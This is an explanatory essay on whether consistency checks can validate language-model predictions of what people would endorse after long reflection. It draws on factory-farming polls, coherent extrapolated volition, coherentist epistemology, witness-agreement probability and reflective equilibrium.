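# Coherent but wrong predictors and the limits of consistency as validation

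## What does a consistency check test when the right answer is unknown?

A consistency check compares a predictor's answers only with its other answers. Researchers use these checks, usually on language models, when they have no answer key because the event is decades away or the question concerns something nobody can observe. A predictor is coherent if its answers agree with one another under stated rules, but a coherent predictor can still be wrong. This matters most where consistency checks are the only test available, such as when predicting what people would approve of if they had thought about it for far longer than anyone ever has.

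Suppose someone asks a model three questions about a ban on factory farming. Would most adults in the UK endorse it today? Would most endorse it after a week of informed discussion? Would most endorse it after very long reflection, given the relevant facts and arguments? All three questions concern the same ban and the same people, but they differ in depth of reflection, meaning how far the imagined process goes beyond people's present views.

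Pollsters can settle the first. In Social Change Lab's *Knowledge and attitudes to factory farming practices in the UK and US*, 56% of UK respondents supported a ban and 22% opposed it; in the US the figures were 45% and 30%. So "most adults would endorse it today" comes out true for the UK and false for the US, at least on that wording. (The wording matters a good deal. Earlier US surveys had found roughly 39–43% support for banning slaughterhouses. Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* describes a 2022 experiment in which respondents first read arguments on both sides: support came out at 20.4%, and at 7.9% among those who also had to explain their answer. Both estimates are imprecise, but they sit well below the earlier ones.)

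The second question takes more work to answer, but people have answered similar ones. Mehr Demokratie's *Fewer pigs, more space* (2026) describes a Danish citizens' assembly on pig farming, in which 31 randomly selected people met five times for about 32 hours in total, heard from scientists, farmers and welfare organisations, and drafted 33 measures that won 97% approval on average. In England and Wales, the animal charity RSPCA convened 44 people for about 25 hours in 2025 to discuss topics that included farming, and every recommendation won at least 75% support, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of such exercises. Neither assembly was asked whether to ban factory farming nationally, but a future one could be. A control group can help separate the effect of discussion from that of other events during the same period. *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*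 (Sanders, 2012) compared people who took part in a three-day deliberation with a control group, and found that the participants' views on immigration and climate change had moved significantly.

No assembly can answer the third question, and the shorter exercises don't obviously indicate an answer either. In *Deliberative Democracy in Action*, Garner reviewed several deliberative forums on the treatment of animals and found some movement towards greater protection. All of it came from new information, and there was no evidence that anyone's values had changed. Very long reflection might change values too.

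### Why anyone wants the third prediction

The best-known reason comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which argued that an extremely powerful AI should be built to act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. In one example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would fulfil his request without helping him.

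The larger motive is moral growth. Many people once thought slavery was normal, and Yudkowsky expects that some ordinary practice today, perhaps keeping chimpanzees in cages, would horrify the people who do it if they thought about it for long enough. An AI that locked in present opinions would lock in that mistake. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to animals. He sees no need to build concern for mammals into the system by hand, because if almost everyone would come to care about them on reflection, a correct extrapolation will include that concern. This reasoning depends on the extrapolation being correct.

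Such a system has to predict reflective endorsement, meaning what a person or group would approve of after a specified process of learning and reflection. Showing the prediction to the people concerned works as a test at what Yudkowsky calls short distance, where a person would readily agree once someone explained the result. At long distance, the present-day person finds the result incomprehensible, so their puzzlement is not evidence for or against the prediction.

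"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" uses "coherent" to mean agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes. A consistency check instead measures whether one predictor's answers agree with each other, which they can do even if the predictor forecasts that humanity will never agree about anything.

### Coherence, correctness and two kinds of error

A prediction is correct if it agrees with the fact it predicts. For the third question, that fact is what reflection would really produce, which assumes that there is such a fact. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) make the same assumption in the general framework of *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, where the true answer exists but is unknown.

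A predictor can be coherent even when the public opinions it forecasts are not. In a 2017 survey that Rethink Priorities discusses, 49% of US adults with an opinion backed a ban on factory farming, while 97% agreed that eating animals is a personal choice. Those attitudes are hard to reconcile, but a model that correctly predicted both percentages would still be coherent, because its task was to forecast what people would tell a pollster.

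Errors can be random or systematic. Suppose 60% of people would back the ban after a week's discussion, and five runs of a model give 52, 66, 61, 57 and 64%. Each run is off, but the errors are random and the average is 60. Now suppose the runs give 72, 86, 81, 77 and 84%. The scatter is the same, but the average is 80. This is systematic bias, error that pushes answers in the same direction, and a thousand more runs would only estimate the wrong figure more precisely. Rethink Priorities gives an example from survey research. If many people who eat some meat answer yes to "Are you a vegetarian?", repeating the survey will reproduce the distortion. Revealing it requires a different question, such as what the respondents eat.

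Where outcomes are available, forecasters commonly measure accuracy with the Brier score: the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. A model that gave 0.8 to majority support today in both countries would score, on Social Change Lab's figures,

((0.8 − 1)² + (0.8 − 0)²) / 2 = (0.04 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.34,

which is worse than the 0.25 it could have had by answering 0.5 to everything. For the third question there is no 1 or 0 to put into the formula.

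### The checks

A consistency check tests whether a predictor's answers obey rules that the true answers must obey, whatever they turn out to be. In Fluri and colleagues' formulation, if some relation holds between the questions, a matching relation must hold between the true answers. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), which also measured the forecasters' accuracy, uses ten such rules for probabilities, including the five that follow.

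F is the probability the model gives, W is the claim that "most UK adults would back the ban after a week of informed discussion", and L is the same claim with very long reflection in place of the week of discussion.

The **negation** check requires that F(W) + F(not W) = 1. Answers of 0.60 and 0.40 pass, while 0.60 and 0.55 fail. The tester has to word the second question carefully. "Most would oppose the ban" is not the negation of "most would back it", because both can be false, as they are in the US figures above. Model answers also vary a little from run to run, so Paleka and colleagues allow some slack and count a pair as a failure once the two probabilities add up to about 1.1.

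The **paraphrase** check requires F(P) = F(Q) when P and Q describe the same event. A model that gives 0.60 to "most UK adults" and 0.45 to "more than half of adults in the United Kingdom" fails it. Both phrases must describe the result of the same poll, because polls with different wording can have different results, as the slaughterhouse surveys showed.

The **Consequence** check requires that F(P) ≤ F(Q) whenever P implies Q. Support from at least two thirds implies support from more than half, so if F(W) is 0.60, the model may give the two-thirds claim a probability of 0.35 but not 0.70.

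The conditional probability check requires that F(W) × F(L given W) = F(W and L). If the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to W and 0.90 to L given W, it must assign 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54 to both being true.

The expected-evidence check requires that F(L) = F(L given W) × F(W) + F(L given not W) × F(not W). The present forecast must equal the average of the forecasts the model would make after learning how the week's discussion went, weighted by the probability it gives each result. Suppose the model gives a favourable week a probability of 0.60, and would give L 0.90 after a favourable week and 0.40 after an unfavourable one. Its present forecast must then be 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.70. If it gives 0.85 instead, its forecast today is higher than the average of its possible forecasts next week, with no evidence to account for the difference.

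This last rule allows a model to forecast that support will climb from week to week. But the model's forecast of one fixed event must not drift in a predictable direction.

Two further checks come from the structure of reflection. Let R(t, x) be the public that the model predicts will result when public x reflects for a time t. The description of a public includes what its members have learned and how many of them back the ban.

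Predicting in successive stages must give the same result as predicting the whole period at once: R(b, R(a, x)) = R(a + b, x). Suppose the model starts from 56% support today and predicts 60% after one week. Starting from that better-informed public, it predicts 63% after a second week. It must also predict 63% when asked about both weeks at once, so an answer of 70% would fail the check.

A repetition check tests whether a model predicts that repeating a completed reflection changes nothing. If R(∞, x) is the public after reflection is complete, then R(∞, R(∞, x)) = R(∞, x). A model contradicts itself if it predicts 80% support at the end of reflection and 88% after the same people repeat the process, because the first reflection was not complete if repeating it changes the result.

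### Why the checks are attractive

These calculations don't require anyone to answer questions. The Danish organisers invited 10,012 people to get 31 regular participants, and the meetings ran from January to April. Paleka and colleagues tested most of their forecasters on 5,000 sets of related questions each, and built another 3,000 checks on events that resolve in 2028, which anyone could run without waiting until then. The arithmetic is no harder when a model predicts the result of a century of reflection than when it predicts the result of a week. Checking a model also avoids influencing people's preferences by asking about them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often form their preferences when asked.

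Consistency checks find mistakes, including some that no human expert could have found by judging the answers one at a time. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any person, on pairs of positions that were equivalent under the rules of the game. It was consistent most of the time, but in some cases rotating or mirroring the board changed its estimate of the winning chances by as much as 69%. Even an amateur can tell that at least one of the two estimates must be wrong, without knowing who is winning. In the same study, OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 broke the negation rule badly on 10.9% of the forecasting questions and broke a rule linking conditional probabilities on 58.8%.

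### Failing and passing

A failed check proves that at least one of the model's answers is wrong, because the true answers obey the rule and the model's answers break it. It does not show which one. If the model gives 0.60 for W and 0.55 for its negation, either number may be wrong, or both. The proof also depends on the rule being valid for the questions asked. A failed negation check proves nothing if the second statement is not the exact negation of the first, and the two reflection checks are valid only if real reflection behaves as they assume, which is open to dispute.

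Passing a consistency check is a much weaker result than failing one. Fluri and colleagues compare their method to any incomplete search for software bugs, which can miss bugs that exist. Yudkowsky makes a harsher point about designers who keep revising a definition of extrapolated volition until the output looks acceptable. He thinks that after a dozen tries, the attempt that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

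Two models can pass the same consistency checks and differ widely in accuracy. In the running example, the model gave W 0.60, gave L 0.90 after a favourable week and 0.40 after an unfavourable one, and so gave L 0.70 overall. Suppose a second model gives W 0.20, and gives L 0.50 after a favourable week and 0.10 after an unfavourable one. To be consistent, its overall forecast for L must be 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.18, and suppose it gives that answer. Both models satisfy the conditional and expected-evidence rules exactly, and either can satisfy the rest. If long reflection would produce a majority for the ban, the first model has a Brier score of 0.09 on that question and the second 0.67. If it would not, the scores are 0.49 and 0.03. The checks use no information about what people would conclude, so they cannot show which model is more accurate.

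## Can agreement among beliefs show that they are true?

The two models just described disagree about the future and are equally consistent. Philosophers have argued for decades about people in a similar position, whose beliefs fit together well and who want to know whether the fit is a reason to think the beliefs true. Coherentism about justification is the view that it is. A justified belief, in this debate, is one that a person holds properly for the sake of believing the truth, and coherentists think that what makes it proper is its coherence with her other beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, most modern coherentists do not also think that coherence makes a belief true. They can agree that "most adults back the ban" is true only if most adults back the ban. (The entry's author, Erik Olsson, is one of coherentism's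 main critics.)

Coherentists usually use "coherence" to mean that beliefs support one another, whereas a consistency check only tests whether they conflict. Roche's *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence* gives the example of someone who believes that this chair is brown, that electrons are negatively charged and that today is Thursday. These beliefs are consistent, but none of them supports the others. In contrast, three reports about a robbery might be that John was at the scene, that he owns the type of gun the robber used, and that he paid a large sum into his bank account the next day. Each of these is more probable if the other two are true, which is how the American philosopher C. I. Lewis defined coherence in 1946.

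Much of the view's appeal comes from an old puzzle about reasons. Lucy believes she will pass tomorrow's exam because she believes she has prepared and did well in earlier ones. Those beliefs need reasons of their own, and so on. Foundationalists say the chain stops at beliefs that get some of their support from something other than beliefs, perhaps experience. A circular chain seems hopeless, because nobody who doubts a claim will accept an argument that assumes it. Laurence BonJour, the best-known coherentist of the 1980s, answered that reasons do not form a chain. On his account, the whole system of beliefs is justified first, by its coherence, and a single belief is justified because it belongs to the system.

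Stern (2004), in *Coherence as a Test for Truth*, distinguishes this theory about the structure of justification from the use of coherence as a criterion of truth. Validating a model by its consistency uses coherence as a criterion, so it doesn't depend on how the puzzle about Lucy is resolved. But the main objection to coherentism applies to both the theory and the criterion.

### The isolation objection

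The objection is that coherence concerns only how beliefs relate to each other, so it is hard to see how it could be a guide to anything outside them.

1. If coherentism is right, the coherence of a system of beliefs is enough to justify the beliefs in it.
2. Whether a system is coherent depends only on how its beliefs relate to one another.
3. Most of those beliefs are about things outside the system.
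4. So the system could be just as coherent if those things were different and the beliefs were false.
5. A feature that the system could have either way is no reason to think its beliefs true.
6. Whatever justifies a belief must be a reason to think it true.

It follows that coherence is not enough, and coherentism is wrong.

The second premise is close to a definition. The third is hard to deny for beliefs about guns and bank accounts, but it is less clear for moral beliefs, because people disagree about whether there is anything outside the system for them to be about. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) illustrates the fourth by pointing out that a well-made novel is usually false and may well be more coherent than reality.

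The fifth premise is too strong. Smoke can occur without fire, but it is still evidence of fire because it is more likely when there is one. The objection needs the premise that coherence would be *just as likely* if the beliefs were false. A coherentist can deny this by saying that when many beliefs agree, their truth is often the best explanation of the agreement, but she must then explain when this is so.

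The alternative systems objection is often confused with this one. For any coherent system, there are others that are equally coherent but contradict it. If coherence were enough to justify beliefs, the beliefs in every such system would be justified for anyone who held them, though at most one of the systems can be wholly true. The forecasters who, after long reflection, gave the ban a 0.70 and a 0.18 chance of majority support are a small example, at least of how consistent views can conflict.

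Either objection can hold without the other. If someone proved that only one fully coherent system is possible, the alternative systems objection would no longer apply, but a critic could still ask what that system has to do with the world. Conversely, once experience influences what people believe, their system is no longer isolated, but several incompatible systems might fit the same experience equally well.

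### A special role for some beliefs

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most influential coherentists have answered both objections by treating beliefs close to experience differently from the rest. Nicholas Rescher began with what he called truth-candidates, propositions that have something in their favour but may contradict one another. His method is to find the consistent subsets to which no further candidate can be added without contradiction, and then accept the most plausible of them. Paul Thagard bases coherence on explanation, so a hypothesis coheres with what it explains but not with competing hypotheses. One of his seven principles, data priority, gives observation reports some acceptability of their own.

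Both theories can exclude a novelist's invented propositions, because these are not observations and have nothing in their favour in Rescher's sense. Critics reply that this is no longer coherentism. If some beliefs start with a little credibility that they did not get from other beliefs, the theory is a form of weak foundationalism, on which coherence can increase credibility but cannot produce it. The isolation objection is then correct that coherence *alone* is not enough.

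BonJour tried to avoid this danger. His special beliefs are "cognitively spontaneous", meaning roughly that they occur to a person without inference, as perceptual beliefs do. He gave them no initial justification, but he required the system itself to contain the belief that a reasonable variety of spontaneous beliefs are highly reliable. A false system can also contain that belief, so the requirement does not by itself connect the system to the world. BonJour's case depends on whether spontaneous beliefs that have no credibility individually can become credible by agreeing, and he thought he had an example of this.

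### Lewis's witnesses

Lewis gave the example of several witnesses, none of them very reliable, who independently tell the same story about a crime. Each report on its own does little to confirm the story, which may have been improbable to begin with. But a lying witness could tell a great many false stories, and Lewis compared the chance of several liars telling the same one to the chance of repeatedly drawing the single white marble from a huge lot. Their agreement would therefore be very surprising unless they were telling the truth.

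Lewis thought that agreement among witnesses supports what they say only if each report has some credibility of its own. BonJour disagreed, writing that if the witnesses are truly independent, "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required", because enough agreement will leave truth-telling as the only explanation. If he was right about the witnesses, coherence can make beliefs credible even when none of them is credible on its own, and the isolation objection fails.

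Probability theory can settle this, once "independent" and "no credibility" have exact meanings. Let A be the claim that John did it, and let E1 and E2 be the first and second witnesses' reports that he did. The witnesses are independent if, once it is given whether John did it, one report has no bearing on whether the other witness will make hers:

P(E2 | E1, A) = P(E2 | A) and P(E2 | E1, not A) = P(E2 | not A).

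Even when two witnesses are independent, if the first is at all credible, her report makes John's guilt more likely, and that makes a second report against him more likely. Independence only rules out influence by other routes, such as a conversation between the witnesses beforehand.

A report has no credibility of its own if hearing it leaves the probability of the claim where it was: P(A | E1) = P(A), and likewise for E2. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, that can happen only if the witness is exactly as likely to make the report when the claim is false as when it is true:

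P(E1 | A) = P(E1 | not A) and P(E2 | A) = P(E2 | not A).

Because the witnesses are independent, the probability of getting both reports if John is guilty is P(E1 | A) × P(E2 | A). If he is innocent, it is P(E1 | not A) × P(E2 | not A). These are products of the same two numbers. So the pair of reports is exactly as likely either way, and

P(A | E1, E2) = P(A).

Each additional witness of the same kind multiplies both sides by the same factor. Michael Huemer published this argument in 1997 for witnesses who all say the same thing. Olsson extended it to witnesses whose reports differ but support each other, such as one who says that Robert has a gun and one who says that he is a professional criminal. Independent reports that individually provide no evidence also provide none together, however well they cohere.

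A numerical example helps show the difference between Lewis and BonJour. Suppose the probability that John is guilty is 0.1 before anyone testifies, which is odds of 1 to 9. Each independent report multiplies the odds by the ratio of its probability if he is guilty to its probability if he is innocent. If that ratio is 2, one report brings the odds to 2 to 9, a probability of 2/11 or about 0.18. Five reports bring the odds to 32 to 9, a probability of 32/41 or about 0.78.

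| Independent reports that agree | Each twice as likely if true | Each 1.1 times as likely if true | Each equally likely either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

Lewis was right that weak witnesses can add up to a strong case. BonJour's witnesses are the ones in the last column.

BonJour's claim that agreement can support witnesses' reports even if no witness is credible individually seemed plausible because chance agreement is unlikely. Suppose there are ten suspects, each equally likely to be guilty, and two witnesses who saw nothing and pick a name at random. The chance that both name John is 1 in 100 whether or not he is guilty, so their agreement is no evidence of his guilt. Truth-telling cannot explain the agreement either, since both witnesses were guessing. Now suppose each witness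 has a 1 in 10 chance of having seen the crime, and guesses only if she did not. Truth-telling becomes a possible explanation, and two reports naming John raise the probability that he is guilty from 0.1 to 0.33. But a single report already raises it to 0.19. Truth-telling can explain the agreement only if the witnesses have the individual credibility that BonJour said they did not need.

Lewis believed that reports of memory have some initial credibility, and that nobody needs to know how much, because enough agreement will make up for any shortfall. Olsson objects that a person who does not know the initial credibility cannot tell how much agreement is enough. In the table, five agreeing reports leave the claim probably true if each report is 2 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, but probably false if each is only 1.1 times as likely. A person who knows only that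 this factor is greater than 1 cannot tell whether five reports are enough.

### Is the more coherent story at least the more probable one?

A coherentist might defend a weaker position. Even if coherence cannot make a claim probable on its own, a more coherent set of reports might still be more likely to be true than a less coherent set, provided the reports in both are independent and somewhat credible.

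An early objection to treating coherence as a sign of truth was that adding an explanation can make a story more coherent but less likely to be true. In one standard example, Jane says that Tweety is a bird and Carl says that Tweety cannot fly. These claims seem to conflict until Rick says that Tweety is a penguin. But all three claims are less likely to be true together than the first two alone. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield concluded in 1994, from a more elaborate case, that coherence does not lead to truth. Their conclusion was premature because they left out the fact that people made these reports, and Rick's report is itself evidence. Luc Bovens and Olsson showed that the longer story can be more probable once the reports are counted.

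Later results are harder to escape. They concern numerical measures of coherence, of which there are many. Two simple ones are

overlap = P(A and B) / P(A or B), and

Shogenji's measure = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)),

which Tomoji Shogenji proposed in 1999. With ten equally likely suspects, two witnesses who both say "Steve did it" score 1 for overlap and 10 on Shogenji's measure. If both say "Steve, Martin or David did it", overlap is still 1, because they agree completely, but Shogenji's measure falls to 3.3, because agreement on something so vague is less striking. If one says "Steve, Martin or David" and the other "Steve, John or James", the scores are 0.2 and 1.1.

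The theorems rule out any measure calculated from the probabilities of the reported claims, including measures that nobody has thought of yet. Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, considers just two independent witnesses who make the same report. Each is either fully reliable, with probability r, or else no better than a guesser, who asserts the claim with a chance equal to its prior probability h. The probability of the claim after both reports is then

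(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h)).

Under this formula, agreement can make a claim with a lower prior more probable than one with a higher prior. Suppose one claim has a prior of 0.5 and another has a prior of 0.1. If r is 0.1, two agreeing reports raise the probability of the first claim to 0.60 and the second to 0.33. If r is 0.5, they raise the first to 0.90 and the second to 0.93. The second claim ends up more probable because two guessers would seldom both have hit on it. Now suppose a coherence measure gives the two pairs of reports different scores. If it gives the less likely claim the higher score, as Shogenji's does, r = 0.1 is a counterexample, since the more coherent reports are then less probable. If it gives the likelier claim the higher score, r = 0.5 is a counterexample for the same reason. Olsson proves that every measure has a counterexample of this kind unless it gives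 all such agreeing pairs the same score, in which case it cannot be used to compare them.

Someone could complain that the two claims had different priors, so other things were not equal. (Olsson replies that the prior cannot be held fixed, because on measures such as Shogenji's it is part of what determines coherence.) The complaint does not touch Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, who hold both the reliability of the sources and the prior probability of the whole story fixed. They compare two sets of three claims. In both sets, the probability that all three claims are true is 0.05 before anyone reports. The sets differ in how the remaining probability is spread:

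- in set S, exactly one claim is false with probability 0.30, exactly two with 0.10, and all three with 0.55;
- in set T, the figures are 0.20, 0.70 and 0.05.

Three equally reliable, independent sources then report the three claims. If a report is ten times as likely when its claim is true as when it is false, S has a probability of 0.61 and T has 0.65. If a report is only twice as likely, S has 0.17 and T has 0.15. With good sources, the main risk is that a single reported claim is false, and that risk is greater for S. Poor sources can easily report two false claims together, which lowers T's probability relative to S's.

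So T is more probable with good sources and S with poor ones. But if coherence depends only on the claims, the quality of the sources can't affect which set is more coherent. Whichever set is called more coherent, some sources make the other more probable. Bovens and Hartmann themselves suspect that the mistake is assuming that any two sets can be ranked by coherence.

### What coherentists can say in reply

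Huemer no longer believes that his 1997 argument refutes coherentism. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (Huemer, 2011), he accepts the mathematics but questions whether the formal conditions capture what coherentists mean. The independence condition was meant to exclude witnesses who copy each other. He thinks a weaker condition is enough, which requires that, given that the first witness asserts A, the second is more likely to assert A if it is true than if it is false.

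Suppose that when a claim A is true, two witnesses both assert it 40% of the time, both stay silent 40% of the time, and only one asserts it the other 20% of the time, with each equally likely to be the one. When A is false, the figures are 10%, 10% and 80%. Each witness asserts A half the time whether or not it is true, so one witness's report alone is no evidence about A. But both assert A four times as often when it is true, so their agreement raises a prior probability of 0.1 to 0.31. Agreement can therefore confirm a claim even when neither report does so alone, as BonJour claimed. However, joint silence also raises the probability to 0.31, and Huemer counts it as a defect that two witnesses can confirm a claim by both failing to assert it.

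Huemer's remedy is to redefine a worthless witness as one whose assertion makes no difference when the other witness does *not* back it up. Suppose both witnesses assert a true claim 40% of the time, exactly one does 40% of the time, and neither does 20% of the time, while the figures for a false claim are 10%, 40% and 50%. One assertion without the other then leaves the probability at 0.1, two raise it to 0.31, and joint silence lowers it. But the first witness asserts the claim 60% of the time if it is true and 30% if it is false, so her word alone raises the probability to 0.18 before anyone has asked the second. A weak foundationalist would call that initial credibility. Huemer has shown that the coherentist's conditions can be satisfied together, but not that witnesses, or beliefs, ever satisfy them. In an earlier review of Olsson's *Against Coherence* (Huemer, 2006), he wrote that it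 was no clearer how a coherentist could justify this sort of assumption than how she could justify the original ones, and he still finds coherentism implausible.

A more radical reply is to stop using probability. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, models the witnesses with Thagard's theory instead. He lists the evidence and the possible explanations, notes which items cohere and which conflict, and accepts the combination that satisfies the most of these constraints. For a lone witness of unknown reliability, "she is truthful" and "she is misleading" tie at two points each, so her report doesn't favor either explanation. With two witnesses there is more to explain, including that their reports agree and that nobody has observed any contact between them. The combination in which both are truthful and independent scores highest, with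 12 points. Poston takes this to vindicate BonJour, and says that the Bayesian proof wrongly assumes that witnesses who lacked credibility before they agreed must still lack it afterwards.

On Poston's own list of constraints, however, the combination on which both witnesses are misleading and have colluded scores 11, only one point less than the winner. That point comes from the evidence that the witnesses had no observed contact. Without it, the two combinations tie, and agreement does not favour the truth over a shared lie. Poston also describes witnesses who each flip a coin to decide what to say. On both his model and the Bayesian one, their matching reports give no support to what they say. Duddy (2014), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, stays within probability theory and finds a different limit to the original proof, which is that the proof does not apply when the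 testimonies also agree on incidental details.

Other defenders accept the impossibility theorems and look for a looser connection between coherence and truth. One counterexample per measure is enough to prove such a theorem, so the proof doesn't show how common counterexamples are. Staffan Angere investigated this with computer simulations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found that higher coherence usually came with higher probability for almost every established measure, though some measures did better than others. Coherence would then be a fallible rule of thumb for judging probability.

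Roche defends a weaker conclusion still, that if all we know is that a person believes some claim, learning that her whole belief system is coherent raises the probability of the claim at least a little. If the claim is true, it is more likely that all her beliefs are true. Beliefs that are all true are consistent, and consistency is necessary for coherence. So the truth of the claim makes coherence more likely, and by a theorem of probability, coherence then makes the claim more likely. (The middle of the argument needs extra conditions, because one fact can make a second more likely, and the second a third, without the first making the third more likely. Drawing a heart makes it more likely that the card is red, and a red card is more likely to be a diamond, but no heart is a diamond.) Roche does not claim that the increase is large. If 1 belief system in 100 were wholly true and 90 in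 100 were consistent, learning that a system was consistent would raise the chance that it was wholly true from 1% to 1.1%.

### One model is one witness

Lewis's argument needs independent reports that each have some credibility. A language model's answers to many questions about what people would endorse after long reflection fail at least the independence requirement, because they all come from one model. Bovens and Hartmann remark that sources acting in unison are indistinguishable from a single source, and Huemer observes that a witness with an improbable, incoherent story does not make it much more coherent by telling it several times. Suppose a model answers five different questions by asserting that long reflection would lead most people to back the ban, and each answer alone would be twice as likely if this were true as if it were false. Starting from a probability of 0.1, five independent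 answers would justify raising it to 0.78. If the last four follow from whatever produced the first, the right figure is 0.18.

The biased model's repeated runs, which averaged 80% when the true figure was 60%, may well be independent of one another *given the model's own estimate*. But Lewis needs them to be independent given the true figure, and they are not. Someone who knew that figure and then saw a run of 86% would have good reason to expect the next run to be too high as well. Agreement between runs is excellent evidence about what the model will answer next time. Huemer notes, in discussing Olsson's book, that human memory has the same weakness, since a person who remembers one thing, rightly or wrongly, is more likely to remember other things that fit with it.

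The coherentists' replies do not obviously help here. Huemer's weaker condition requires that a model's second answer be more likely to match its first if the first was right than if it was wrong. If a model works out all its answers from one general outlook, the second answer will match in either case. Poston's extra point relied on evidence that the witnesses had no contact, and there is no such evidence for a single model's answers. Huemer also suggests that coherence depends partly on who is speaking, but a consistency check cannot use this suggestion because it would give the same score to five answers from one model and to the same five answers from five strangers.

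The credibility of each individual answer is a separate matter and may vary from question to question. A model that has learned from opinion polls and accounts of citizens' assemblies is not isolated from the world in the way a novel is. Its answers about present opinion probably have some credibility, and people can test them to estimate how much. There is no track record for its predictions about the results of very long reflection. The model might predict a majority for the ban whatever reflection would really produce, because its prediction comes from the attitudes of the people who wrote its training text. Its answer would then be just as likely if it were false as if it were true, which is the case in the last column of the table. The fifth premise of the isolation objection depends on the same condition. Agreement among such answers would not make them more credible, however many there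 were.

The weak foundationalist hopes that credibility spreads from the answers people can test to the ones they cannot. Coherence passes it on only through the model's own beliefs about how the two are connected. Suppose an assembly met for a week and a majority of the public it represented came to back the ban. The first of the two models would then have to give majority support after long reflection a probability of 0.90, and the second 0.50, since those were their initial conditional forecasts. Both would have taken in the same outside evidence and stayed consistent. They would still disagree about how a week's discussion bears on the result of a much longer one, which the assembly did not test.

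## Can a coherent account of people's considered values be wrong?

Both models are meant to predict the result of long reflection. On the standard philosophical account, people reflect on their values by making their moral beliefs fit together, so a correct prediction would describe a fairly coherent set of values. Coherence may therefore seem to be stronger evidence of accuracy here than it is with witnesses to a crime.

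### Making judgments and principles fit

Reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls set out in 1971, aims to produce a coherent account of a person's considered values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. A person starts from her considered judgments, the ones she makes when she is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, and has nothing to gain from the answer. She looks for general principles that would account for these judgments. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises one or the other, and she continues until her principles and judgments agree.

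Suppose Maria thinks it is wrong to make an animal suffer badly just to make food a little cheaper. She also thinks that today's pig farms are acceptable. Then she becomes convinced that the farms make pigs suffer badly just to make pork a little cheaper. She could make her views consistent again by deciding that the farms are wrong, or by narrowing her principle so that it protects dogs and cats but not pigs.

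If Maria only resolves conflicts like this one, she reaches what Rawls called a narrow equilibrium. He preferred a wide equilibrium, which she would reach by also considering rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other fields, such as what biologists know about pigs. Ideally she would consider every plausible principle and argument, though Rawls doubted that anyone could. What people would endorse after very long reflection, given the relevant facts and arguments, is close to the wide equilibrium they would reach.

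### Coherent fictions

Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that nothing in this procedure connects its result to the truth. He thought that greater coherence makes beliefs better justified only if some of them are credible to begin with, and that believing something does not make it credible. An observation report can be credible because of how the observer came by it. A firm moral conviction has no such source, so Brandt gave it the same status as fiction and asked, "Is one coherent set of fictions supposed to be better than another?" This is the isolation objection applied to ethics, and the witness arithmetic supports it. If Maria would be just as likely to hold each of her convictions whether or not it was true, and the convictions are independent in Lewis's sense, their agreement does not make them any more likely to be true.

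In 2010, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath described the extreme case of a man whose considered judgments include a duty to kill people at random. He may be intelligent, calm, well informed, disinterested and completely sure of himself. Rawls's conditions don't exclude his judgment, and he could build a coherent set of principles around it. Admitting only reasonable judgments at the start would exclude it, but most defenders of the method refuse to do this because reflection is supposed to determine which judgments are reasonable. Another reply compares the man to a scientist so committed to creationism that he reaches absurd results while apparently following proper procedure, and notes that we don't blame science for him. But the creationist's colleagues can cite fossils as evidence against him, and Brandt complained that ethics has no equivalent evidence.

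Michael DePaul conceded part of the objection in his dissertation, *Intuitionism, Reliability and Reflective Equilibrium* (1983). He offered no guarantee that reflective equilibrium leads to truth, but argued that no other method leads to rational moral beliefs. That may reassure someone deciding what to believe, but it is less help in judging whether the result is right, since rational people can be mistaken.

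Norman Daniels had a different concern, that a wide equilibrium may be less wide than it looks. Suppose someone is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and therefore adopts the theory that people are never responsible for their choices. If he then cites the theory as further support for his conviction, he counts one judgment twice. Daniels therefore required that the judgments supporting a person's background theories be different from those supporting the person's moral principles. This gives beliefs only some of the independence that Lewis required of witnesses. Maria's views about how to treat pigs and about which animals have minds may rest on different judgments and still come from the same upbringing. If that upbringing misled her about animals, both sets of views may be wrong.

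The most direct answer to Brandt is that reflective belief has some credibility. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, points out that nobody can rule out either that moral truth depends on what people believe under good conditions or that it is independent of us and we grasp it by reflecting. If either is so, a claim that people accept after careful reflection is more likely to be true than a similar claim that nobody accepts. If neither is so, their acceptance is at worst no evidence, provided that removing distortions from people's thinking does not tend to lead them away from the truth. Knight assumes that it does not, which seems reasonable. So reflective belief is evidence, though Knight agrees that it is weak. This is Lewis's position again, and it has Olsson's difficulty, since nobody knows how much agreement would be enough.

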